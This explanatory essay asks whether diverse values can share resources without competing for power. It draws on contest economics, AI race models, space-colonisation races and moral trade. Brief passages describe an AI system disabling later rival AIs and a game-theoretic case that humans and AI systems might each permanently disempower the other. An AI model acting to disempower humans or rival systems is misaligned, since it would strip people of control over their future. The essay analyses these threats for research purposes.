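# Pluralism without rivalry: can diverse values be kept without competition for power?

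## What is the difference between dividing power and competing for it?

Pluralism in the control of resources means that people or groups with different values each have a share. A country where Catholics, Muslims and atheists all own land and run schools is plural in this sense, and so is a world of sovereign states with different constitutions. People who recommend such arrangements over concentrated power often give two reasons together: different ways of life each deserve some room, and the people who follow them keep one another honest by competing.

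Rivalry is open-ended competition in which one holder of power can enlarge its share at another's expense. Two farmers of different faiths who have a surveyed boundary, registered deeds and a working court live in pluralism without rivalry over land. Without the deeds and the court, they may have to guard the boundary at night, even though their values haven't changed, because effort or force can now move it.

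A power holder is a person, group, state or AI system that controls enough resources to shape the long-run future. Settled shares are holdings whose limits the holders have agreed on and some mechanism enforces, so no holder can enlarge its share through effort or force. A partition is the act or agreement that divides resources into settled shares.

Settled shares may still change hands by sale, if the terms allow it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In its epilogue, people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some buy other people's galaxies. A critical essay, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), instead proposes inalienable shares, which could not be sold, used as collateral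 or leased for a thousand years. It cites as a warning the voucher privatisation that followed the Soviet collapse, when ordinary Russians largely sold their shares in state companies cheaply and control passed to a few hands within a decade. Nobody can seize a galaxy under either design, but if shares are tradable, sales alone can concentrate widely held ownership in a few hands.

### Three questions inside the word "multipolar"

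"Multipolar" is a term from international relations for a world with several independent centres of power and no authority above them. Writers on AI have borrowed it, and they tend to conflate three questions when they use it: how many different values are represented among the holders of power, whether a holder can enlarge its share by effort or force, and whether an authority stands above the holders. The answers can vary independently, and much confusion comes from assuming that one settles the others.

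*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) infers competition directly from differing values: "Differing values would result in competition among AI systems." Yet the same passage allows that such systems might share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function (a single scoring of outcomes) to protect the people they serve. The competition would then stop, even though those people still wanted different things. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) defines "multi-AI competition" as a situation in which several systems have different goals, each has only partial power over the world, none can destroy or control another, and this lasts for a significant time. The definition confuses competition for power with something close to a settled division of it.

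The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if there is one superintelligence and multipolar if there are several, whether those cooperate or fight. To argue for preferring several, they suppose that each new system has a ten per cent chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be humanity's advocates, and even a minority can matter inside a coalition. They weigh this against the danger of long, fruitless warfare in which humanity becomes a civilian casualty. In this argument, the benefit comes entirely from the variety of values that hold power, while the danger comes from systems fighting over that power.

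The contest can also destroy the variety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI system that wants to disable all later ones before they can protect themselves. It succeeds whenever

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the second system's delay behind the first. With average values of 6 for attack, 60 for lag and 3 for defence, a single survivor is almost certain. With 30 for attack, 15 for lag and 3 for defence, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent. The model assumes the wish to attack, so it gives no evidence about how common that wish would be. It does show that pluralism resting on contested shares depends on timing that nobody may control.

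Whether parties fight also depends on the rules they live under. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing on AI and private law, use formal game-theoretic models to argue that humans and AI systems are likely, under present law, to face a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict does both great harm. They propose letting AI systems make contracts and hold property, as corporations already do, which would work without changing anyone's goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes a similar choice for two nations, which can jointly own one powerful AI system that serves both or build separate systems and race. Their values are the same in either case. These arguments are theoretical, but they are enough to refute the claim that difference by itself produces rivalry.

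Crossing the number of values with the security of shares gives four cases.

| | Shares settled | Shares contested |
|---|---|---|
| Many values | A million people each own a distant galaxy and decide what to do with it | Settlers of every creed keep whatever star systems they can grab and defend |
| One value | A single ideal of pleasure governs all of reachable space | The houses of Lancaster and York fight over the English crown |

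The million galaxy owners come from *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), also from Forethought, calls the free-for-all among settlers "galactic anarchy". It also mentions a "hedonium shockwave", an expansion that turns everything it reaches into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Shares hardly matter in that case, since nobody with another purpose is left. The dioceses of a single church are a more ordinary example of one creed with fixed boundaries.

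A world that had converged on one creed could still be violent, because people who share the same values can fight over who holds power. Lancaster and York had the same religion and largely agreed on how England should be ruled, but they went to war over who should rule it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised AI, predicts a similar struggle inside any organisation that holds ultimate power, where competition for the top post would favour the ruthless.

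It is useful to count values by what their holders would do with resources. A million people who each want the universe filled with copies of themselves could be described as sharing one value, but they count as having a million because their plans for the resources are incompatible. Lancaster and York count as sharing one value, because they would have governed England in much the same way.

### One authority at the top

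The remaining question is whether an authority stands above the holders of power. It is the one people most readily confuse with the number of values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for a world with such an authority, "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

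"Agency" is very broad here. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if it required its followers to favour one another, which would make joining advantageous for everyone else. A general convergence of values would qualify even without a government. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

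A singleton, a world order with one top authority, "need not be monolithic", in Bostrom's words. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could decide what it does. A single top authority is therefore compatible with one set of values or with thousands, and also with rivalry, since parties and factions can struggle for control of it. Shares of power can also be secure with no authority above them, at least in principle. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing one (defence dominance), neighbours may leave each other alone because an attack would use up more than it gained.

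Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) gives a concrete example of one authority over many values. It borrows its name from Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. Neyman's version is an artificial superintelligence (ASI) confined to keeping the peace between countries. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the attack could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would also stop extortion and premature claims to space. National governments would still handle murders and ordinary disputes, and countries would remain free to differ and to bargain. This is not a full partition, because the ASI protects borders on Earth but in space only blocks claims until people are in a better position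 to decide.

Bostrom writes that in a world of separate states, if one state ruins itself, others may invade or overtake it. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the sight of a happier neighbour may inspire reform. He concludes that none of these checks would help against a bad singleton. Invasion requires that one state can take another's share, but emigration and example require only that several societies exist and that people can move between them or see across the border. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might keep an internal variety of societies for that reason. Such variety would guard against the failure of a society under the singleton, but much less against the failure of the singleton itself.

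### Kinds of competition, from war to argument

War is the extreme case, in which one holder of power takes by force what another already has. Extortion is similar, because the threat achieves what an attack would.

A race for unclaimed resources takes nothing that anyone already holds, but whatever one racer claims is no longer available to the others, and speed decides who gets it. Space is the obvious place for such a race. According to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion, but its rules on property and the oversight of private bodies still let states extend their jurisdiction there. Forethought's piece on galactic anarchy raises the worry that racers would waste the energy of whole stars on faster probes, though it says the size of this waste is very unclear.

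In market competition, a seller who loses a customer keeps its land and factory, and property can be transferred only with the owner's consent. This is milder than a race, but it can become worse. A commenter on the essay against the *AI 2040* epilogue argues that, past a certain point of inequality, the rich use their wealth to take more, for instance by paying for laws that suit them. The shares are then no longer settled, regardless of who legally owns what, because one party's effort is changing their limits.

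Communities also compete for members. If people are free to leave, a city or religious order that treats them badly may lose them to another without losing any territory. Argument is the mildest kind of competition, because a holder who loses an argument keeps its whole share of power and uses it differently. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) suggests that a dictator surrounded by yes-men would do a poor job of reflecting on their own values, and that a few dozen equals who disagree might do much better. But argument also has risks. One reply to Neyman's proposal raises the possibility of a superintelligence set to disrupt a rival country's culture, and notes that it would be hard to say where legitimate influence stops.

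Settled shares rule out war, and if they cover everything, they also rule out races for unclaimed resources. The critic of *AI 2040* proposes only a partial division, which would allocate everything within the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each more distant shell of space to a later competition or civic process. If people chose competition, a new race could start whenever a shell opened.

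Market competition, competition for members and argument can all continue when shares of power are settled. In each, the outcome depends on choices by the people whose money, home or opinion is at stake. A partition allows these kinds of competition but does not guarantee them, because its terms might forbid sale, or its holders might forbid their people to leave. Anyone who praises competition between powers as a safeguard should therefore say which kind they mean.

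The estimated benefits of diversity can depend heavily on this difference. *The value of moral diversity* puts the best number of power holders at roughly ten thousand to a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen living people do, though it calls its figures very sensitive to guesswork. In one of its central models, the holders bid for space resources at an auction. The article counts conflict separately, as a drawback of diversity, so its estimate of the benefits already assumes something close to settled shares.

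### Why the question has become pressing

For most of history, no one could decide how to divide all resources. Writers on advanced AI think this may soon change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI that speeds up its own development could also replace human labour in industry, after which output might double every few years or even every few months. It calculates that solar farms in space capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output, at ten per cent efficiency, would supply more than a billion times the energy humanity uses today. On this view, nearly all the resources that people or their successors will ever use are still unclaimed.

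Few actors may be in a position to claim the solar system's unowned resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could grab them and so turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting material one. In November, Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026) carried an episode of the organisation's podcast, *ForeCast*, about why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and why that prospect could shape a US-China bargain even if no space race happens.

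Powers with compatible aims might also fight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. A race to superintelligence could shift power quickly and leave each side unsure where it stood. The fear of being overtaken may then be enough to start a conflict.

The sceptical essay *on owning galaxies* argues that plans for who will own which galaxy lack imagination, since property rights are an odd human custom and human survival is itself fragile once superintelligence exists. This is a serious objection to any forecast in which people's present wealth becomes ownership of galaxies. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between dividing power and competing for it, which does not depend on the holders being human. If several powers with different values survived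 the transition to superintelligence, they would still have to divide what they could reach or fight over it.

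## What does rivalry cost, and which costs would a division remove?

Competition is negative-sum when it leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. Two heirs who spend half the value of a house on lawyers, each trying to win all of it, are in this position, because they could have sold the house and split the money. They disagree about who deserves the house, but both would rather keep the money they spend on lawyers. Such losses serve nobody's values, so even rivals with nothing else in common have a reason to coordinate. They may still fail, for instance because each doubts the other would keep the agreement.

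### Spending to win a prize

The simplest model of such a loss is a lottery in which each rival buys its own tickets. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the economics of these situations, applies the model to lawsuits, lobbying, election advertising and war. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending:

chance of winning = own spending / everyone's spending.

A rival's expected gain is this chance times the value of the prize, minus what the rival spends. Rivals don't get their spending back, even if they win.

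Suppose two rivals want a prize worth 100, and each spends 10. Each has an even chance and expects to gain 40. If one of them raises its spending to 20, its chance rises to two-thirds and its expected gain to about 47, while the other's expected gain falls to about 23. The other now has a reason to spend more too. The escalation stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no rival can do better by changing its own spending alone. For *n* equal rivals and a prize worth *V*, each then spends

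(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

and keeps *V*/*n*² on average. For a prize worth 100, this gives:

| Number of rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average | Each would get from a free, equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

The two rivals have even odds after spending 25 each, just as they would if each had spent 1. If they instead divided the prize of 100 equally and enforcement cost 10 in all, each would have 45, compared with 25 on average from the contest. The division would be worth having as long as it cost less than the 50 they spend competing. For ten rivals, the limit is 90.

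A valuable prize also attracts more rivals. In Corchón's version with free entry, people join until the contest pays no better than productive work. If the prize is worth 100 and work pays 1, ten people enter. Together they spend 90 on the contest and give up 10 in earnings from work, which uses up the whole value of the prize. If work pays 4, five people enter, spend 80 and give up 20, so the total is again 100. Dividing the prize among the first few claimants therefore saves little if newcomers can reopen the division.

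These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the rivals value the prize equally, pay the same for effort, don't mind risk and judge their odds correctly, and that their spending affects only who wins. The losses are smaller if effort has less influence on the outcome. Corchón models this by raising each rival's spending to some power before comparing the amounts. With a power of one half, two rivals spend only 12.5 each, so a division is worth having only if it costs less than 25. With a power of zero, spending has no effect on the odds, so nobody spends anything. Enforcing settled shares saves the cost of the contest in the same way, because effort can no longer win anyone a larger share.

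Unequal stakes can give one side a reason to prefer the contest. Corchón shows that a rival who values the prize more than about 2.41 times as much as its opponent does better by competing than by accepting an even chance at it. If the prize is worth 300 to one rival and 100 to the other, the contest is worth about 169 to the first, while an even chance is worth only 150. If the prize can be divided, though, a 60–40 split gives the first rival 180 and the second 40, while the contest would leave the second with about 6. Both are then better off than in the contest, provided that enforcing the split doesn't use up their gains.

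In this kind of lottery, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, rivals who overestimate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025, *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*). The paper also finds that overconfidence draws in more entrants. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of players, increasing it further lowers their effort.

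The spending may also be partly useful. Suppose that prospectors racing for land build roads, and that each unit they spend adds half a unit to the land's value. By Corchón's equations, two rivals now spend 50 each, twice as much as before, because the land is worth more to the winner. The prize grows from 100 to 150, so each can expect 75 from it. After subtracting the 50 spent, each is left with 25, the same as before, because the extra spending equals the land's whole gain in value.

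Whether a division saves anything overall also depends on what the competitors' spending does for everyone else. Two drug companies racing for a patent might spend 50 between them, but if patients gain more than 50 from the research, stopping the race would be a mistake. Corchón notes that a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would stop many contests, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidise others, such as research and development.

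### Arms that answer arms

An arms race can begin even if neither state wants anything the other has. A state that is content with its borders may build up its army because it can't tell whether its neighbour is content too, and the neighbour may do the same. In the basic lottery model, only the ratio of spending matters, so two states that each spend 25 on their armies are as evenly matched as two that each spend 1. The extra 24 each spends is wasted, but neither can safely cut its army alone.

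The two sides could agree to smaller armies without settling who should own what, since equal cuts leave the balance of power unchanged. But agreeing on a border doesn't remove the need for an army if the neighbour still has one and nobody enforces the border. A division therefore reduces military spending only to the extent that each side trusts that the border will be enforced.

Some of this spending goes toward weakening the other side. Corchón includes sabotage among the efforts a contest can reward. Sabotage costs more than the saboteur spends, because the victim also loses output.

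### Haste

Rivals can also pay for speed by giving up safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

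capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who succeeds; if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is

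1 − μ / (*en*)

for *n* teams, or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, the probability is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to one half, the risk disappears for two teams and drops to 60 per cent for five.

The race in this model is negative-sum, because if both teams took full precautions, each would still have an even chance of winning and there would be no disaster. Unlike the heirs' legal fees, much of the harm from a disaster could fall on people who never entered the race. The teams don't take that harm into account, so the case for an agreement is stronger than it would be if only the teams stood to lose.

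Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. In the two-team example, the probability of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent once the teams know how capable they are. When everything is public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind. A plan that begins with inspections could therefore raise the danger if it created openness before an agreement on safety. More teams usually mean more risk too, but they can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

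Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects, agreeing on common aims, and making agreements that move the teams away from the equilibrium. Dividing the proceeds could help in a similar way. If the losing team were guaranteed a share of what the winner's AI produced, it would lose less by coming second, which in the model means lower enmity. But the guarantee would have to hold after the other team had won. The model is also theoretical, assumes a single winner, and uses numbers that aren't based on data.

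### How much would a race in space waste?

Rushing can waste resources as well as reduce safety. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who travel from star to star, grow at each one and then launch "seeds" towards others. He assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so the first to land takes possession. If colonies at the front could regularly found more than one new colony each, some colonists could give up part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. This continues until no growth is left to give up, so at the leading edge, on average only one of all the seeds launched from a colony survives to found another.

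Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Some resources survive the race because exploiting them takes too long for people in a hurry. But those who fall behind, if they retain their ancestors' preferences, keep chasing the front instead of building lasting civilisations. Ten years later, in Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

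Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, concludes that speed would consume a much smaller share of resources than Hanson suggests. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so competition acts over many generations. Sandberg considers probes that cross much longer distances in a few hops, launched by a civilisation that can turn matter into energy at will. He estimates that the mass of one solar system would be enough to send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10²² destinations, roughly the number of stars in the reachable universe, at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. The fuel is a tiny fraction of the resources the probes could claim.

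Starting early is not always an advantage in a race, either. Over a billion light years, travelling faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so competitors may prefer to wait for better technology. Sandberg adds that a weaker group may still want to launch early and in secret, since it would lose an open race between mature civilisations.

Two of Sandberg's exceptions could waste a lot of resources. Collisions with dust limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both sides have reached that limit, a side can improve its odds only by sending more probes. Sandberg calls these extra probes "lottery tickets", and they could absorb any amount of resources, much as the contest for a prize does. Conflict, or fear that others will take whatever is left unused, might also push people to use resources too soon. Sandberg cites work suggesting that most of the resources' value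 lies in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰.

Racing also stops being worthwhile eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach and racers run out of places to claim. Anyone who wants resources for some other purpose has no reason to use up the last of them on racing. Forethought's doubt about the size of the waste depends on whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to put it into faster or more numerous probes. If not, the worst version of the race is physically impossible. The case for early rules about space therefore rests more on preventing conflict and premature use than on saving fuel. Sandberg thinks those rules would have to exist before the settlers lose contact with one another, because nobody could coordinate the settlers afterwards.

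### What a division leaves in place

Guarding and monitoring would still be needed after a division, and might increase. Even if attacking an occupied star system were hopeless, owners could still race for unclaimed ones, so a division of space would need some way to monitor departures. Forethought's proposed guardian, a superintelligent AI aboard every probe, would track industrial build-up, new AI systems and the use of computing power, possibly in every large industrial facility. Some of this surveillance is meant to prevent disasters that could spread between star systems, which would be a danger even without competition for territory.

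Watching has drawbacks beyond the material resources it uses. Forethought accepts that its plan would conflict with some ideas of privacy and self-determination, and that a fault shared by all the guardians could endanger every settlement at once. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only a narrow code. In the lottery example, an enforcement cost of 10 made the division an easy choice. A society that valued its privacy highly might put the full cost above 50, which would make the contest the less bad option.

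A division doesn't remove duplicated effort either. If ten holders each spend 3 on the same piece of research, they spend 30 on work that needed only 3, although none of them is trying to take anything from the others. Secure borders don't make them pool the work. Forethought makes the related point that independent star systems would find it hard to jointly fund scientific research and defence against aliens, though everyone might want both. Some duplication is useful because separate teams may make different mistakes, but a division doesn't ensure that the holders duplicate only what is worth duplicating.

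Some parties may want the contest itself. Suppose one of the two rivals for the prize of 100 gets satisfaction worth 30 from competing, whatever the result. The contest is now worth 55 to that rival, so it would refuse an equal division that left it with 45. The other could offer it 56 of the 90 that remain after enforcement and keep 34, more than the 25 it could expect from competing. No such bargain is possible if the first rival cares only about racing or conquest. Forethought mentions "locust" value systems, whose holders want only to acquire and consume resources. No fixed share would satisfy such a holder, and its neighbours would have to maintain defences against it.

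## Which benefits of pluralism survive when shares are fixed?

Much of what people hope to gain from pluralism depends on who owns what, so it would remain if nobody could take anything from anyone else. If a landowner wants to keep an ancient wood standing, she can, because she owns it. She doesn't have to outdo her neighbours, and a fight over boundaries would only put the trees at risk.

### The chance that somebody has good values

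A single ruler with poor values could waste everything. If thousands of people share power, at least one may want to do something very good with a lot of resources, and may be able to buy those resources cheaply if the others have little use for them. Forethought built a simple model of this idea and partly based its estimate of the best number of power holders on it.

In the model, "bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or an untouched wilderness. "Easygoers", the great majority, want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest. An auction distributes the resources of space, so the rivals don't fight anyone. The easygoers bid up prices nearby, while distant galaxies stay cheap and go to the bodhisattvas and rivals in proportion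 to their numbers. The future's score in the model is the share of those distant galaxies that bodhisattvas control.

Let *p* be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, *q* the proportion of rivals and *N* the number of power holders, drawn at random. The chance that none of them wants distant galaxies is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ, and the score is then zero. If at least one does, the bodhisattvas' share is on average *p*/(*p* + *q*), because that is the chance that any holder who wants distant galaxies is a bodhisattva. The expected share is therefore

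*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With 100 holders, there is about a 2 per cent chance that any of them wants distant galaxies, so the bodhisattvas' expected share is half that, or 1 per cent. With 10,000 holders, the chance is about 86 per cent and the expected share is 43 per cent. The share then levels off at 50 per cent, because adding holders brings in rivals as fast as bodhisattvas. If rivals were ten times as common as bodhisattvas, the share would level off at 9 per cent, and a few thousand holders would bring it close to that limit.

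Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies three guesses: that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those who would do so start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. If the true figure is near one in a million, it takes around a million holders to have a good chance of including one.

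The auction matters because it makes ownership depend on what people are willing to pay. If the two sides fought for the galaxies instead, the bodhisattvas' share would also depend on how much each side spent on weapons.

### One holder who could ruin everything

More holders also means a greater chance of including somebody terrible. Forethought adds "destroyers" to the model, people who would wreck the universe if they could, for example by setting off a physical process that spreads through space and destroys whatever it reaches. A single destroyer reduces the score to zero. If *d* is the proportion of destroyers, the expected share becomes

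*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

With bodhisattvas and rivals still at one in 10,000 each, this gives the following expected shares:

| Number of holders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | almost 0 |

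If one person in 10,000 is a destroyer, the best number of holders is about 5,500, and even then the expected share is only 19 per cent. Forethought guesses that the true rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Allowing for that uncertainty, it finds that adding holders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that.

But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. The other holders would probably see the danger coming, and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. Forethought therefore gives destroyers less weight than the benefits of diversity, some of which keep growing until there are about a million holders, and arrives at a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶.

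A hundred officials who seized power together would probably be much more alike than the randomly chosen people in the model, so they might add little more variety than one of them alone. Forethought also assumes that the correct values are linear, so each added galaxy is worth as much as the last. It thinks the case for diversity is probably stronger if those values are satiable. Its best guess is that the ideal number of holders is above the range, because the models leave out some reasons for sharing power widely. Going from one ruler to 10,000 does far more good in the model than going from a million to a billion, so a coup by a small group looks much worse than an unequal economy with millions of owners.

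### Insurance and fairness

Adding holders can still make the future safer after it has stopped improving the average. If there were no destroyers, about 20 of 100,000 holders would want distant galaxies, and the bodhisattvas' share would typically be within 11 percentage points of a half. With a million holders, about 200 would want distant galaxies, and the share would typically be within 4 points of a half. Anyone who especially fears a future with nothing good in it therefore has a reason to prefer the larger number.

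This insurance covers only mistakes that owners make independently and that stay within their own borders. If a million owners relied on the same AI adviser, and it had a subtly wrong idea of happiness, they could all make the same mistake. Fixed shares also make it harder to move resources to a view whose merits people recognise only later, although owners could still sell their resources, give them away or change their minds.

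Someone who doesn't know which moral view is right can also guard against error with a smaller sacrifice. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that a tiny fraction of all resources could satisfy some views almost completely. If five such views each received 1 per cent of the galaxies, a linear view that would otherwise have received them all would lose only 5 per cent of the value it could have achieved. If any of the five turned out to be right, the future would be nearly perfect.

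Forethought's model leaves out some reasons for sharing power, including fairness. If everyone has an equal claim to resources that nobody made, one person shouldn't own all of them, however wisely that person would use them. Competition doesn't strengthen this claim and may keep it from being met, since the strong usually do better in a contest. But fixed shares can also be unfair. A hundred shareholders could divide the universe among themselves and respect one another's property while everyone else got nothing.

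Sharing power fairly can conflict with keeping it from destroyers. Even at Forethought's lowest rate, eight billion power holders would include about 80 destroyers. If a rule against destroying the universe could be enforced, it would be hard to justify keeping nearly everyone else out of power because of those 80.

### Trading across moral differences

People who disagree about morality can also do each other favours. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about, and both think the world is better for it.

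Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. Each side must control something, such as a diet or an income, but neither needs the power to take anything from the other. States have made similar deals. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) describes one from 1987, in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. There have been more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since.

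Some moral trades let people stop funding opposing efforts. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then see the two original donations as having the same net effect as $500 for their own cause, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for that cause. Settled shares would remove the need for some deals like this one, because there would be less to fight over, but deals like Victoria and Paul's would still be useful.

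The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet. She could check, or they could each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which they can't prove with a contract. Ord adds that someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. On a larger scale, an owner could plan something horrible in a galaxy in order to sell a promise not to do it, which is close to a threat.

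Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities were open to moral trades between political opponents. More people accepted a deal about party politics than one about abortion, and people with strong views were less willing than others. Respondents' main practical worry was whether they could believe the other side. Pelc expected that telling people that members of Congress trade votes would make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing. The results are encouraging about attitudes, but they don't show how many people would keep their side of a deal for years.

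Moral trade also gives only limited support for diversity. Someone who likes blueberries benefits if her neighbour prefers raspberries, because they can swap. Pelc argues that moral views are different, because although Victoria gains from trading with Paul, she would gain more if he agreed with her about animals. Trade reduces the losses from disagreement without giving either of them a reason to want more disagreement. Someone confident in her values would choose a world that shares them, so the case for diversity is stronger for people who think they might be wrong.

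### When moral trade gains little

Trade works best when people want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that wants a comfortable, familiar society in the Milky Way and another that wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get nearly everything they want.

The gains are smaller if both sides have linear values and want the same galaxies. Suppose one owner cares only about pleasure, another cares only about freedom, and each has one galaxy. Without trade, each gets one galaxy's worth of value. They might instead agree to build societies in both galaxies that are pleasant and free. If these achieve 80 per cent of the possible pleasure and 80 per cent of the possible freedom, each owner gets 1.6 galaxies' worth of value. If they achieve only 40 per cent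 of each, each owner gets 0.8 and would do better alone. With two owners, even a perfect compromise can only double each owner's value. A hundredfold gain would need at least 100 owners and a compromise almost ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that such a compromise would usually exist.

People who seem to agree may gain the least from compromising with each other. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in the world, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could let Claudia protect the forests around her temples without giving up much worship, but she and Bob can't build a temple that satisfies both of them.

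Pelc describes a more hopeful case, in which each person cares intensely about one issue and is indifferent to everyone else's. With no costs or barriers to trade, such people could do as well as a society in complete agreement, because each would gladly follow all the others' rules. This could work for habits, since one person can avoid meat, use open-source software and stop littering at the same time. It works less well for galaxies, because matter that someone has turned into a temple can't also be a wilderness.

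### Goods that everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible if people have some values in common. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. The term comes from Paul Christiano's essay *moral public goods* (2020), which describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. Giving a coin to a peasant is therefore worth only a hundredth of a coin to a noble, so no noble gives. But a tax of one coin on every noble would send a thousand coins to the peasants, which is worth ten coins to each noble, so all the nobles would vote for it.

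Forethought applies this reasoning to its million galaxy owners. Everyone can use their galaxy for a private project, such as simulating copies of themselves, or for a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. They value the shared good a thousand times less than their own project and don't care about anyone else's project. If *N* owners all fund the shared good, each gets *N*/1,000 units of value:

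| Number of owners | Value to each if all fund private projects | Value to each if all fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

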